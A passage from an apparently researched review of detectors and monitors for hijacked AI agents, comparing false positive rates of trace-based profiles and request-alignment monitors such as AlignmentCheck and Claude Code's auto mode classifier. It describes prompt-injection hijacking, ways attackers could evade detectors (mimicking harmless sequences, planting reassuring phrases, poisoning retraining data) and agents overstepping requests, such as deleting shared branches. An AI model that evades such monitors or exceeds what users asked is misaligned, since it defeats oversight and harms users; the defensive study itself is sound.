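The sequence model gained 0.095 to 0.144 in each domain, and the combined regression gained 0.025 to 0.052. But the behaviour-only regression still has the highest score in every column. In three of the domains, the modified combined regression ranks sessions in almost exactly the same order as the behaviour-only one (rank correlation of at least 0.997). In effect, it has learned to rely on the behaviour features when the tools are unfamiliar.

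A fallback depends on the features it relies on, and on AgentDrift these mostly measure the length of the tools' results. The low false positive rates were also measured on familiar sessions in which only the tool names were hidden. The paper gives no false positive rates for the modified detectors in the held-out domains, where the tasks and the text change too. Hiding tool names is easy enough to be worth doing anyway, but a security team shouldn't expect it to bring the false positive rate on a new domain down to 6%.

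### Harmless sessions that resemble attacks

A harmless session can look suspicious for reasons other than an unfamiliar tool. For AgentDrift's hard negatives, Pinjari and Saint-Germain told the language model to put alarming but legitimate content in one or two tool results and to keep all recipients inside the user's organisation. Such content includes a genuine invoice that the user has to pay and an IT department's request to change a password.

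The researchers searched the traces for 26 suspicious terms, such as "security notice" and "forward all". At least one term appeared in 97.3% of the hard negatives, 71.0% of the attacked traces and 23.9% of the ordinary harmless ones. A detector that relied only on these terms would flag the hard negatives more often than the attacks.

Hard negatives can change the verdict on a detector completely. At its training threshold, Abbasi and colleagues' combined regression flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. Its recall is 77.1%, so if 20 of 1,000 sessions are attacked, it produces about 15 true alerts. The number of false ones depends on what the other 980 sessions look like:

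| Harmless sessions | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 116 | 0.117 |
| 27% hard negatives, as in the test set | 188 | 0.076 |
| All hard negatives | 379 | 0.039 |

Precision varies threefold across the three rows, even though the detector and the attack rate are the same. Testing only on ordinary sessions can therefore make a detector look much more useful than it would be in a finance department, for example, where urgent payment requests are routine. Nobody has measured how common unusual but harmless sessions are in real use.

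Abbasi and colleagues had included 1,050 hard negatives, labelled harmless, in the training data. The regression still flagged more than a third of the new hard negatives, probably because it lacks the information that would show they are harmless. It uses tool counts and the length of results, but not the wording or the recipients' addresses.

A simple regression that Pinjari and Saint-Germain built flags hard negatives and ordinary harmless sessions at much closer rates, 11.6% and 10.5%. One of its six features counts recipients outside the user's organisation, who appear in about 10% of sessions in each group but in 54% of attacked sessions. This regression detects only 55% of attacks at its threshold, so its low rates aren't directly comparable with those of the combined regression. Still, the contrast suggests that hard negatives help most when the detector has a feature that separates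 them from attacks.

Abbasi and colleagues didn't train the same detector without hard negatives, so their results don't show how many false positives these examples prevent. *Speak When You See It* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a very different setting, using an assistant that watches people on video as they carry out a task and warns them about mistakes. Without training examples of moments that called for no response, the assistant raised false alarms on 48% of the steps that people had performed correctly. Adding such examples reduced this to 25%. Changing only the balance of answers in the existing data did not remove the false alarms.

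The choice of examples also mattered there. The assistant raised a false alarm in 7.3% of its checks on correct steps when the training examples were matched to the moments that did call for a response, compared with 18.3% when they came from random moments in the same steps. This is closer to a direct test of the choice of examples against their number than anything in the Sophos study, though it concerns video and few training runs.

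Hard negatives that repeat the same phrases can make a detector easier to fool. About three-quarters of those in AgentDrift mention an audit address at the user's own company, and a similar share mention a transfer. Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute this repetition partly to the single worked example in their instructions to the model. A detector that reads text could learn to treat these phrases as signs of harmless behaviour, and an attacker could then include them to avoid detection. The researchers recommend checking for this by hiding amounts and the attackers' target domains in the test data.

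### Foreign data as normal or as abnormal

Researchers can also give training data from another domain the opposite label. In *Anomaly Detection in Human Language via Meta-Learning*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2025) tried to detect unwanted text from only a few labelled examples. They used three collections, containing spam text messages, false claims about COVID-19 and hateful tweets. Their model trained on thousands of small practice tasks, called episodes, each with a few labelled texts and some others to classify.

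Their main method averages the embeddings of the labelled normal texts, does the same for the abnormal ones, and assigns each new text to the nearer average. In a quarter of the episodes, the normal and abnormal texts came from different collections, so the model might have to pick out spam messages among ordinary tweets. This was meant to stop it from relying on words that mark an anomaly in only one collection.

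These cross-domain episodes raised the AUROC from 0.951 to 0.972 for spam, from 0.807 to 0.853 for false claims and from 0.854 to 0.901 for hateful tweets. But Singla and colleagues noticed that the model gave higher anomaly scores to anything that didn't closely resemble the normal examples. Recall improved, but false positives sometimes increased too. For instance, a harmless tweet about a niche topic might now trigger an alert. They suggest adjusting the threshold on normal data to compensate, but give no false positive rates.

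The model may flag harmless messages it has never seen more often than it did in the test, because the test set may overlap with the training set. All 4,825 harmless text messages were reportedly in the training set, yet the test set contains 482 harmless messages.

An invented example shows why the label matters. Suppose each session has a single score for how strange it looks. Normal sessions average 1, attacks average 7, and the detector assigns each session to the nearer average, so the cut-off is 4. A designer then adds harmless sessions from another domain, which average 3. All three groups are the same size.

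| Label given to the foreign sessions | Normal average | Abnormal average | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Abnormal | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Normal | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |

Treating the foreign data as normal rather than abnormal can reduce false positives but increase missed attacks. If the data count as abnormal, the detector flags both a harmless session that scores 3.5 because it uses a new tool and an attack that scores 4.2. If they count as normal, it flags neither.

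Labelling foreign data as abnormal makes sense where harmless behaviour rarely changes. For example, a filter for text messages will seldom meet a legitimate message that reads like a news article. But agents frequently get new tools and tasks, so a session that is foreign now may become routine later. Labelling it abnormal would train the detector to raise the false alerts it is supposed to avoid.

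If all the unfamiliar examples in training are labelled normal, a classifier can learn that unfamiliar means safe, and an attacker could exploit this by choosing an unusual tool. The safest design includes unfamiliar examples of both harmless and attacked sessions. Hiding tool names does this automatically because it affects both kinds of session equally. Sophos' later method similarly collects both malicious and harmless unusual data.

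## The case for learning each agent's own normal behaviour

A company's coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, while its invoice assistant reads two emails and makes one payment. A detector that allows both has to accept a wide range of behaviour, so a hijacked invoice assistant can go undetected by staying within that range. Supporters of local profiling conclude that normal behaviour is specific to each agent and deployment, and that developers shouldn't aim for a general detector. They argue that a detector should instead learn what each agent usually does with its tools and flag departures.

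Some of Abbasi and colleagues' results support learning each agent's own normal behaviour. Their detectors ranked AgentDojo runs no better than chance after training on AgentDrift, but the same designs reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks. The highest score came from the word-based detector, which mostly recognised the benchmark's fixed attack phrases.

Local profiling also requires an agent's behaviour to be regular enough to learn. *Automata from Agent Traces* tested this by building a finite-state machine (a map of states and the permitted steps between them) from each of twelve public collections of traces. The machines had only 7 to 43 states, but they reproduced held-out traces from the same collections almost perfectly, with a fitness of at least 0.997 out of 1. This suggests that new sessions follow familiar paths, but it doesn't show that bad sessions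 deviate from them. The researchers predicted failures using features of the agent's behaviour at each state, with an AUROC of up to 0.94.

### An older argument from network security

Sommer and Paxson made a similar argument about computer networks in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Most machine learning assumes a closed world, in which the training examples cover every kind of case the system will meet. This works for a program that reads handwritten digits, because each new image shows one of the ten digits in its training data. As Abbasi and colleagues note, Sommer and Paxson place anomaly detection outside this assumption. Nobody can collect examples of everything that harmless users might do, let alone of every attack. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding cases similar to its training examples than at recognising something new, as an anomaly detector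 must.

This is a reason to narrow the detector's task. The fewer things an agent does, the closer its training data come to covering all of them. But a local profile may still not cover all normal behaviour. Sommer and Paxson warned that traffic varies more than people expect even within one network, and an agent can likewise behave in a new way without anything being wrong.

### How TraceAegis builds and uses a profile

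*TraceAegis* gives a detailed method for building a local profile. Its main example is a clinic's agent that reads a patient's symptoms and recommends departments to visit. The system needs only the tool calls, with their arguments and results, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. It has four steps:

1. **Arrange the tools in levels.** Each tool starts at the level of its earliest position in any normal trace. Suppose that one trace looks up symptom keywords, asks for a recommendation, then calls orthopaedics and psychiatry, while another calls psychiatry before orthopaedics. Each department comes third in one of the traces, so both go on level 3. The algorithm then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the traces.
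2. **Split the traces into units.** A unit follows one path down the levels. The first patient's trace becomes two units: keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics, and keywords → recommendation → psychiatry.
3. **Turn the units into rules.** A language model extracts the conditions behind each outcome, such as "knee pain → orthopaedics". It then merges units with the same sequence of tools into a broader rule, such as "knee or arm pain → orthopaedics", and drops conditions that look like outliers.
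4. **Check new traces.** The system splits a new trace in the same way and flags it if any unit is missing from the profile. If every unit is familiar, a language model checks whether the conditions match the rules. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails this check even though the sequence of tools is familiar.

Splitting the traces should prevent many false positives. With 18 departments, patients could need 306 ordered pairs of departments and 4,896 ordered triples, but the detector has only 18 units to learn. A patient who needs a new combination still produces a trace made of familiar units.

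The researchers tested this by removing the levels. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the false positive rate rose from about 3% to about 49%, based on the reported precision and recall. The rules also became muddled. One, for example, combined visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology.

### What the profile improved

The test data come from the clinic agent and a simulated purchasing agent, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. Half of the abnormal traces follow a sequence that never occurs in normal use, because the user's message or a tool's response contained a request outside the agent's job. The other half follow a familiar sequence but contain a logical error, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

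*TraceAegis* compares each language model on its own with the same model using the profile. The paper doesn't report false positive rates (FPRs), but they can be calculated from its other scores if we assume each test set contained 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. Each cell gives the FPR, then recall.

| Language model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, with profile | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, with profile |
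|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% / 76% | 36% / 93% | 1% / 35% | 22% / 71% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2% / 78% | 8% / 97% | 2% / 49% | 6% / 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% / 58% | 16% / 94% | 5% / 39% | 1% / 86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% / 82% | 9% / 97% | 3% / 75% | 12% / 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5% / 78% | 3% / 96% | 4% / 76% | 7% / 93% |

The profile raised recall in all ten comparisons, often by a lot, but the false positive rate rose in five, fell in four and stayed the same in one. Learning the agent's own behaviour therefore did much more to catch anomalies than to prevent false alerts. If 1% of sessions were abnormal, only about 23% of the clinic alerts and 12% of the purchasing alerts would be real, even with DeepSeek-V3.

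Real agents may also be harder to profile than the two test agents, which follow a fairly fixed workflow. The length of a test trace also gives some indication of its class. The clinic agent's normal traces average 4.7 calls, compared with 3.4 for unfamiliar sequences and 6.6 for familiar sequences with broken logic. The researchers didn't test what happens when the tools change. Zavrak also criticises the method for needing labelled templates for each scenario.

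In a more realistic trial, a technology company's own testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities, and the system caught 132 of 140 altered sequences. In one attack, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running its final checks. Nothing in the text was overtly malicious, so a detector that only looked for suspicious wording would probably have missed the attack. The paper gives no false positive rate for this trial.

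### Praetor's map of permitted calls

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor as a behavioural firewall for agents with structured workflows. Praetor compiles records of verified tool calls into a finite automaton, a map like the finite-state machines above, and uses embeddings to check the calls' arguments. For the invoice assistant, the map might permit looking up a payee after reading an email, but not exporting the address book.

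Such a map leaves out any tool that was absent from the records. If a company replaces a fifth of its tools and the agent uses all tools equally often, about two-thirds of five-call sessions will include at least one new tool. Dang ran a test with 20% of the tools replaced. However, Abbasi and colleagues point out that the test covered only harmless traffic, so it can measure how often the firewall disrupts legitimate work but not whether it still stops attacks.

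Dang's evaluation is stronger on attackers who try to look normal, which is the obvious way to beat a local profile. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only Dang's has attackers who adapt to the detector. According to *Behavioral Firewalls for AI Agents*, a summary of the work, Dang built 1,000 attacks by splicing together fragments of harmless call sequences to serve a malicious goal. Some of the simulated attackers had also seen part of the normal traces and tried to work out the firewall's limits from them.

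### Agent-Sentry's record of where values come from

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) adds the origin of each argument to the profile. When an agent makes a payment, the account number might come from the user's request, the company's own records or an outsider's email. Agent-Sentry has the agent report the source of each value and partly verifies the answer by searching that source's text.

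A classifier then sorts each action into allowed, blocked or ambiguous. One version uses XGBoost with 17 features, such as the share of arguments that come from untrusted sources. The other combines eleven hand-written checks into rules. For ambiguous actions, the system looks up sensitive values in a list built from earlier harmless sessions, and a language model judges whatever remains. Both versions learn from labelled attacks as well as normal behaviour, so neither is strictly an anomaly detector.

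Sequeira and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,299 harmless and 2,081 attacked sessions from seven agents. They also tested the system on 126 harmless sessions in which the same agents, with the same tools, did the tasks they originally came with. The table shows the average false positive rate across the seven agents.

| Training data | Test data | XGBoost version | Rule version |
|---|---|---|---|
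| New benchmark | New benchmark, held-out sessions | 3.6% | 10.7% |
| New benchmark | Original tasks | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| Original tasks | Original tasks, held-out sessions | 30.9% (with a tenth of the new benchmark added) | 12.9% |
| Original tasks | The same sessions | Not tested | 4.9% |

The XGBoost version's rate rose tenfold although no tool had changed. Sequeira and colleagues attribute this partly to the way users phrase their requests. Most requests in the new benchmark directly state at least one sensitive value, such as an account number, so the detector had learned that these values usually come from the user. In the original tasks, a typical user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the detector treated the account number from the file as a possible attack. The original tasks also contained sequences of tools that the detector had not seen. A profile can therefore go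 out of date when the users change, even if the agent stays the same.

The rule version gives the most direct support for using local data. Rules based on about 100 harmless sessions from the original tasks had a lower false-alert rate than rules based on 3,299 from the new benchmark (12.9% against 20.9%) and blocked nearly as many attacks (93% against 95%). These averages are based on few sessions per agent, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The abstract's figure of "95.1% of benign executions" allowed (a 4.9% false-alert rate) comes from testing the rules on the sessions used to build them.

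### Two systems with separate profiles

Pathak and colleagues, most of them at IBM, also trained detectors on one system at a time. They report 4,275 traces from a stock-market assistant and 894 from a research-writing assistant. The first number seems to be a misprint for 4,725, which is both the sum of the reported normal and anomalous traces and the product of 525 requests, three prompt styles and three models.

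| Method | Accuracy, stock-market assistant | Accuracy, research-writing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (trained on labelled faults) | 98% | 95% |
| SVDD (trained on normal traces) | 96% | 90% |

The researchers split each system's traces into training, validation and test sets, and they never tested a detector trained on one system on the other. The results show that a detector can work well on the system it was trained on, but they don't show that one trained on another system would do worse. Even when trained on the research-writing assistant's own traces, XGBoost flagged about 6 of the assistant's 49 normal test traces.

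Both sets of traces mix several language models and instruction styles. A local profile can therefore cover some variety, provided its training data includes it. An organisation that regularly switches an agent between three models can collect traces from all three and treat them as one agent's normal behaviour.

### Combining local and shared baselines

A compromise is to compare each session with several baselines. Suppose an agent reads 400 files in one session, far more than usual. The user may request a similar audit every quarter, which would make the session normal for that user though not for the agent. An alert is easier to justify if the session is also unusual for the user and for the organisation's other agents.

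Peer groups, such as all the coding agents in a company, can also help new agents. A simple method blends the two averages:

baseline = (n·a + k·g) / (n + k)

where a is the agent's own average over n sessions, g is the group's average, and k sets how many sessions the group's average counts for. Suppose that coding agents read 40 files per session on average, a new one reads 100, and k is 20. After 5 sessions, the new agent's baseline is 52 files. After 200 sessions, it is about 95, close to the agent's own average.

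Comparing an agent with its peers can also help explain a sudden change in its behaviour. If 30 agents slow down on the day their model changes, the new model is a likelier cause than 30 separate hijackings. But a shared change isn't always harmless, because a compromised tool that all 30 agents use could change their behaviour at once.

Organisations could also exchange peer-group baselines, which would give a company's first coding agent a starting point, but another company's agents may have different tools and workflows. An attacker who obtained the shared baseline would also learn how much activity passes as normal.

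There is little direct evidence for these combinations. Neither *TraceAegis* nor Pathak and colleagues compared a local baseline with a shared one. The closest test comes from Sequeira and colleagues, whose XGBoost version's false positive rate fell only from 35.6% to 30.9% when it trained on local sessions and a small part of the other benchmark. They didn't report a version trained on local sessions alone, so it's unclear whether the mixture helped. In a related test, adding the identity of the model behind each session to the input of Sanna's pooled detector barely changed its accuracy.

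### New agents, changed tools and bad habits

A new agent has no history, and a short history can be misleading. Sequeira and colleagues' shopping agent had only 11 harmless sessions from the original tasks. In their cross-validation, the XGBoost version flagged 7 of them and the rule version flagged 3. The researchers attribute the XGBoost result to the lack of data. Simple rules may be a better choice for new agents, though 11 sessions are far too few to be sure.

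A profile also becomes less accurate when the system changes. *LumiMAS* (2025), which monitors systems made up of several agents, tested a detector after changes to the application:

| Change | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 90% | 27% |
| Tools | 100% | 89% |

After the tools changed, the detector caught every anomaly only because it flagged almost everything. A company that uses local profiling and adds tools every month could get a burst of false alerts each time, then have to retrain the detector. Introducing new tools gradually would at least let the company collect normal traces while the old tools are still in use.

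Retraining creates another problem, because the new traces may include attacks or faults that nobody has noticed. An attacker could gradually train the profile to accept malicious activity, a risk Axelsson identified in older detectors. Even without an attacker, if an agent has always sent more customer data to an outside service than it needs to, a profile built from its history will treat this as normal. Comparing the agent with a peer group might reveal the fault, unless the other agents share it.

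The existing systems offer limited protection against attacks in the records used to build the profile. *Behavioral Firewalls for AI Agents* treats such attacks as out of scope. *TraceAegis* drops rare conditions when it summarises its rules, which may remove an isolated attack. But later traces can only add relationships to its map of the tools, not remove them. A single attacked trace among the "normal" ones could therefore make a dangerous sequence look familiar permanently, leaving only the check on conditions to catch it.

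Stricter screening of the training data reduces this risk but can make false positives worse. If a security team leaves out every session the old profile flagged, it also leaves out harmless sessions with new tools, and the new profile will keep flagging sessions like these. The team therefore has to review at least some flagged sessions by hand, which is most of the work an automatic baseline was supposed to save.

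## The case for judging actions against the user's request

Suppose the company with the invoice assistant replaces its payment software, and `send_payment` becomes `ledgerpay_transfer`. The next morning, a user asks the assistant to pay the March invoice from Norwood Paper. The agent calls the new tool with "Norwood Paper" as the payee and 312.40 as the amount. Because the tool is new, a local profile or a detector that counts tools could raise a false alert. But anyone who compares the action with the request can see that the user asked for this payment.

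An action monitor has a language model judge whether an action serves the user's request. Usual behaviour differs between agents, but that question is much the same for an agent that pays invoices as for one that books flights. A capable model should therefore be able to answer it without training on the particular agent's behaviour.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) presents Meta's open-source safeguards for agents, including an action monitor called AlignmentCheck. The first version of PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for malicious text, was designed to detect hijacking attempts from the text alone. It raised too many false positives because it lacked the user's request, so Meta limited the second version to explicit attack phrases.

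### How AlignmentCheck reaches a verdict

After each action, AlignmentCheck gives a language model the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the latest action. A step includes the tool's name, its arguments and any reasoning the agent wrote. AlignmentCheck leaves out the tools' results because an attacker who controls a web page could otherwise use them to plant instructions for the monitor as well as the agent.

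The prompt asks whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. Its rules are lenient:

| Latest action | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Related to the request, even if only indirectly | Aligned |
| Unrelated, but with no apparent effect, such as waiting | Aligned |
| Unrelated, with an apparent effect | Misaligned |
| Doubtful | Aligned |

The prompt also contains worked examples. If the user wants a summary of news about renewable energy, searching for news is aligned, but opening the user's private notes is not. The model writes a short observation, explains its reasoning and ends with true or false.

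AlignmentCheck flags the whole session if it flags any step. In one AgentDojo run, the user asked the agent to visit Dora's and Eve's websites and send them feedback. AlignmentCheck accepted the visit to Dora's site but flagged the next step, a visit to a site that the user hadn't mentioned.

This rule makes long sessions more likely to raise false alerts. If the monitor wrongly flags a harmless step with probability q, and its errors are independent, it flags a harmless session of n steps with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At q = 3%, that is 14% for five steps and 46% for twenty. Real errors are probably not independent, since misreading a request may lead the monitor to misclassify several steps in a row, but longer sessions are still more likely to raise false alerts.

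Leaving out the tools' results also hides some attacks from the monitor. If an attacker forges the Norwood invoice and changes the account number, the agent's payment still looks like what the user asked for. The monitor can't tell that the number came from an outsider, which Agent-Sentry does record.

### Results on AgentDojo and AgentDrift

Chennabasappa and colleagues first tested AlignmentCheck on 300 harmless and 300 attacked scenarios of their own. Running on Llama 4 Maverick, it detected over 83% of the hijackings at an FPR of 2.5%. On AgentDojo, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless tasks that the agents completed without a flag fell from 47.7% to 43.1%, so the monitor flagged about one in ten of the harmless runs that had succeeded, roughly four times the rate on Meta's scenarios.

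Abbasi and colleagues then ran the released prompt with two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and trained neither model on AgentDojo or AgentDrift. They left the agent's reasoning blank, so the monitor received only the request, the tool names and arguments. A yes-or-no verdict can't rank sessions, so they calculated AUROC from the highest probability of "true" at any step for Llama and from the number of flagged steps for Claude. The other rows use AlignmentCheck's own rule.

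| | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **AgentDojo** | | |
| AUROC | 0.930 | 0.934 |
| Recall | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| FPR | 17.3% | 3.8% |
| Precision if 2% of sessions are attacked | 0.096 | 0.320 |
| **AgentDrift** | | |
| AUROC | 0.856 | 0.817 |
| Recall | 84.7% | 87.4% |
| FPR | 22.1% | 31.3% |
| Precision if 2% of sessions are attacked | 0.073 | 0.054 |

The monitor's ranking of the AgentDojo runs is the best evidence for this approach, since every detector trained on AgentDrift ranked the same runs no better than chance. The monitor also did well across AgentDrift's five domains, with an AUROC between 0.829 and 0.925 for Llama. In each domain, it beat the combined regression and the sequence model when they had been trained without that domain. The step-embedding detector beat the monitor in four of the five domains, though it may have benefited from the shared wording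 of AgentDrift's traces.

The precision of the alerts is much less impressive. With Llama, an analyst would read about nine false alerts for every real one on AgentDojo and about thirteen on AgentDrift. Claude's false positive rate (FPR) of 3.8% on AgentDojo would reduce this to about two false alerts per real one, but the figure rests on only about 15 flagged runs, and the 95% interval for the precision is 0.20 to 0.59. Some of these flags came from Claude refusing to answer, because the released code flags a step when it can't parse the model's output. Without the refusals, the FPR would be 2.8%.

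Claude raised far fewer false alerts than Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo but more on AgentDrift, so a security team couldn't choose the better model from results on one dataset. Llama also generated the AgentDrift sessions and may be less likely to flag them as anomalous, which may partly explain the difference. AgentDrift's many hard negatives may also contribute.

The monitor usually did not flag attacks that the agent had resisted. Llama flagged 21.2% of the 4,987 unsuccessful attacks on AgentDojo, and Claude flagged 6.3%. A word-based detector trained on AgentDojo flagged 30.8%, since the attack text is present whether or not the agent obeys it.

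### How far the results depend on the test

Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind, so the AUROC of 0.93 could be too high. AgentDrift appeared more than a year after the prompt, so Meta could not have refined the prompt for it. The lower AUROCs on AgentDrift, 0.856 and 0.817, may better predict performance on an unfamiliar dataset, even though Llama may have an advantage on text it wrote.

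The monitor also relies on meaningful tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every name in AgentDrift, Llama's AUROC fell by 0.091, to 0.765, although they had predicted a fall of less than 0.05. The new payment tool in the earlier example causes no trouble because the name "transfer" describes what it does. If the supplier had called it `lp_exec_7`, the monitor would have had to infer its purpose from the payee and the amount. Including a description of each tool might help, but Abbasi and colleagues didn't test this.

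Two broader benchmarks test how well language models judge agent traces. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 503 safe and 497 unsafe synthetic traces that use 1,954 tools. The models read a complete trace and decide whether it is safe, which is a wider question than whether each action serves the user's request. The false positive rates below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

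| Model | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 99% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B (trained to judge traces) | 89% | 61% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B (a specialised safety model) | 4% | 1% |

GPT-5.4 has the highest F1 score in the study but more than twice the false positive rate of Gemini 3 Flash. If 2% of sessions were unsafe, only about 4% of GPT-5.4's alerts and about 7% of Gemini 3 Flash's would be correct. The false positive rates are probably higher than they would be on everyday sessions, because Li and colleagues created safe and unsafe versions of the same scenarios, and in some of the safe ones the agent meets an attack and resists it.

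The results also qualify the claim that the question keeps its meaning everywhere, because a question can mean the same thing in two domains and still be much harder to answer in one of them. GPT-5.2 classified 90.8% of the traces correctly on R-Judge, an older benchmark with shorter traces, but only 69.0% on ATBench. It had no training on either, so training on local habits can't explain the drop. ATBench has longer traces and more tools, and some of its risks take effect several turns after they enter the session.

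*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 general language models with 7 specialised safety models on more than 1,000 traces, and the general models consistently did better. Performance correlated strongly (0.79) with scores on tests of handling structured data, but hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Some errors may therefore come from misreading a tool call rather than misjudging its purpose. Accuracy held up on longer traces, and detection improved in the later stages because the models had more of the agent's behaviour to go on. Even so, longer sessions still bring more chances for error under AlignmentCheck's any-step rule.

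### The cost of checking every step

In the Dora and Eve example, AlignmentCheck took 0.9 seconds for the first step and 1.5 seconds for the second. If the agent waits for each verdict, a 50-step session could take about a minute longer.

Each check also rereads the earlier steps. Without a length limit, the model reads n(n + 1)/2 step records over a session of n steps, which is 15 for five steps and 1,275 for fifty. AlignmentCheck shortens long traces to limit this, and software can store the processed text between calls, but the monitor still takes far more computation than a regression on ten features.

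A smaller model would need less compute, but Chennabasappa and colleagues found that small Llama models raised many more false alerts. On AgentDojo, Llama 3.1 8B blocked attacks but also stopped much of the harmless work. They recommend full checks mainly for agents that handle sensitive data or critical actions, and are exploring checks that run only when the stakes are high.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that already works somewhat like this. In auto mode, a classifier takes over most of the decisions about whether Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may run an action. File reads and edits inside the user's project skip the classifier. For other actions, a language model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision about whether to block, and leans towards blocking. The model reasons through the case and decides again only if its first decision was to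 block.

Like AlignmentCheck, the classifier does not use tool results. Unlike AlignmentCheck, it also leaves out the agent's own explanations. Chennabasappa and colleagues include the agent's reasoning because it sometimes shows that a hijacked agent is following a website's instructions. Anthropic removes it because it could lead the classifier to approve a bad action. In Anthropic's tests, including the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

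### False alerts in daily use

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls that its employees' agents had made. The quick check blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, and these figures are based on only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the other actions were harmless.

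The 0.4% is a rate per action and AlignmentCheck's rates are per session, so they aren't comparable. If errors were independent, a harmless session with 50 such actions would have an 18% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, so the 10% isn't a false positive rate.

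A false block does little harm in this system. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. The software involves a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This is much less disruptive than suspending the agent and revoking its credentials, so a monitor can make more errors and still be acceptable.

Many users would otherwise have to approve each action themselves, so they would get alerts about mostly harmless behaviour. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The experiment supports Axelsson's concern that people stop paying attention when most alarms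 are false, although the testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the outcome.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer for the coding agent Codex. It is a second agent that decides whether the first may take actions that cross the boundary of its isolated environment. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it reviews. If nearly all reviewed actions are harmless, the false positive rate is at most about 1% per reviewed action. To assess how disruptive the reviewer was, OpenAI compared its decisions with actions that users had approved in March 2026. But people also approve dangerous actions, as Anthropic's experiment shows, so the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of those actions.

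A separate OpenAI monitor checks coding sessions after they finish. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months, from tens of millions of internal sessions. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions, far below the rates on AgentDojo and AgentDrift. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported, but nobody knows how many incidents both it and the employees missed.

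### When the request is vague

A monitor can only compare an action with what the user wrote, and users often leave a lot unsaid. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code project. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

The two monitors would probably treat the deletion differently. Under AlignmentCheck's rules, it is related to the request and therefore aligned. Anthropic's rules treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so auto mode would block it. AlignmentCheck's more lenient reading raises fewer false alerts on harmless steps the user didn't mention, but it misses more overreach. So whether an action "serves the request" depends partly on how much freedom the monitor's designers think a request gives the agent.

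The classifier still makes mistakes under the strict rules. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it classified a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

An outside stress test of auto mode produced much worse results than Anthropic's own tests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the test, which varied how specific the user's request was, how much an action could affect and how risky it was. Auto mode blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions (19.8%) and let through 115 of 142 dangerous ones (81%). Of the dangerous actions it let through, 51 never reached the classifier. The scenarios covered only four kinds of maintenance task, and another Claude model did much of the labelling, with some human checks. The results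 are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they suggest Anthropic's 0.4% may not hold where requests are often ambiguous.

Judging actions against the user's request does not catch harm that the user asked for. If a user asks an agent to steal a colleague's files, copying them serves the request, so AlignmentCheck's question gives no grounds for flagging the action. An organisation that worries about its own staff needs rules about what agents may do, regardless of who asks.

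Such rules bring back some of the local knowledge that the approach was meant to avoid. Anthropic lets organisations list the code repositories, storage and internal services they trust, because sending a file to an unfamiliar address may be routine in one company and a leak in another. After testers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic gave it more context, including whether a repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. The share of test attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic doesn't report how the extra context affected false positives. A company can supply such context in writing on an agent's first day, without collecting any traces.

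## Does the ability to rank suspicious sessions carry over to new data?

If a detector still ranks attacked sessions above harmless ones on new data, a security team can reduce false positives by moving the alert threshold. If it ranks them no better than chance, any threshold will flag about the same share of harmless and attacked sessions, and the team has to change the detector.

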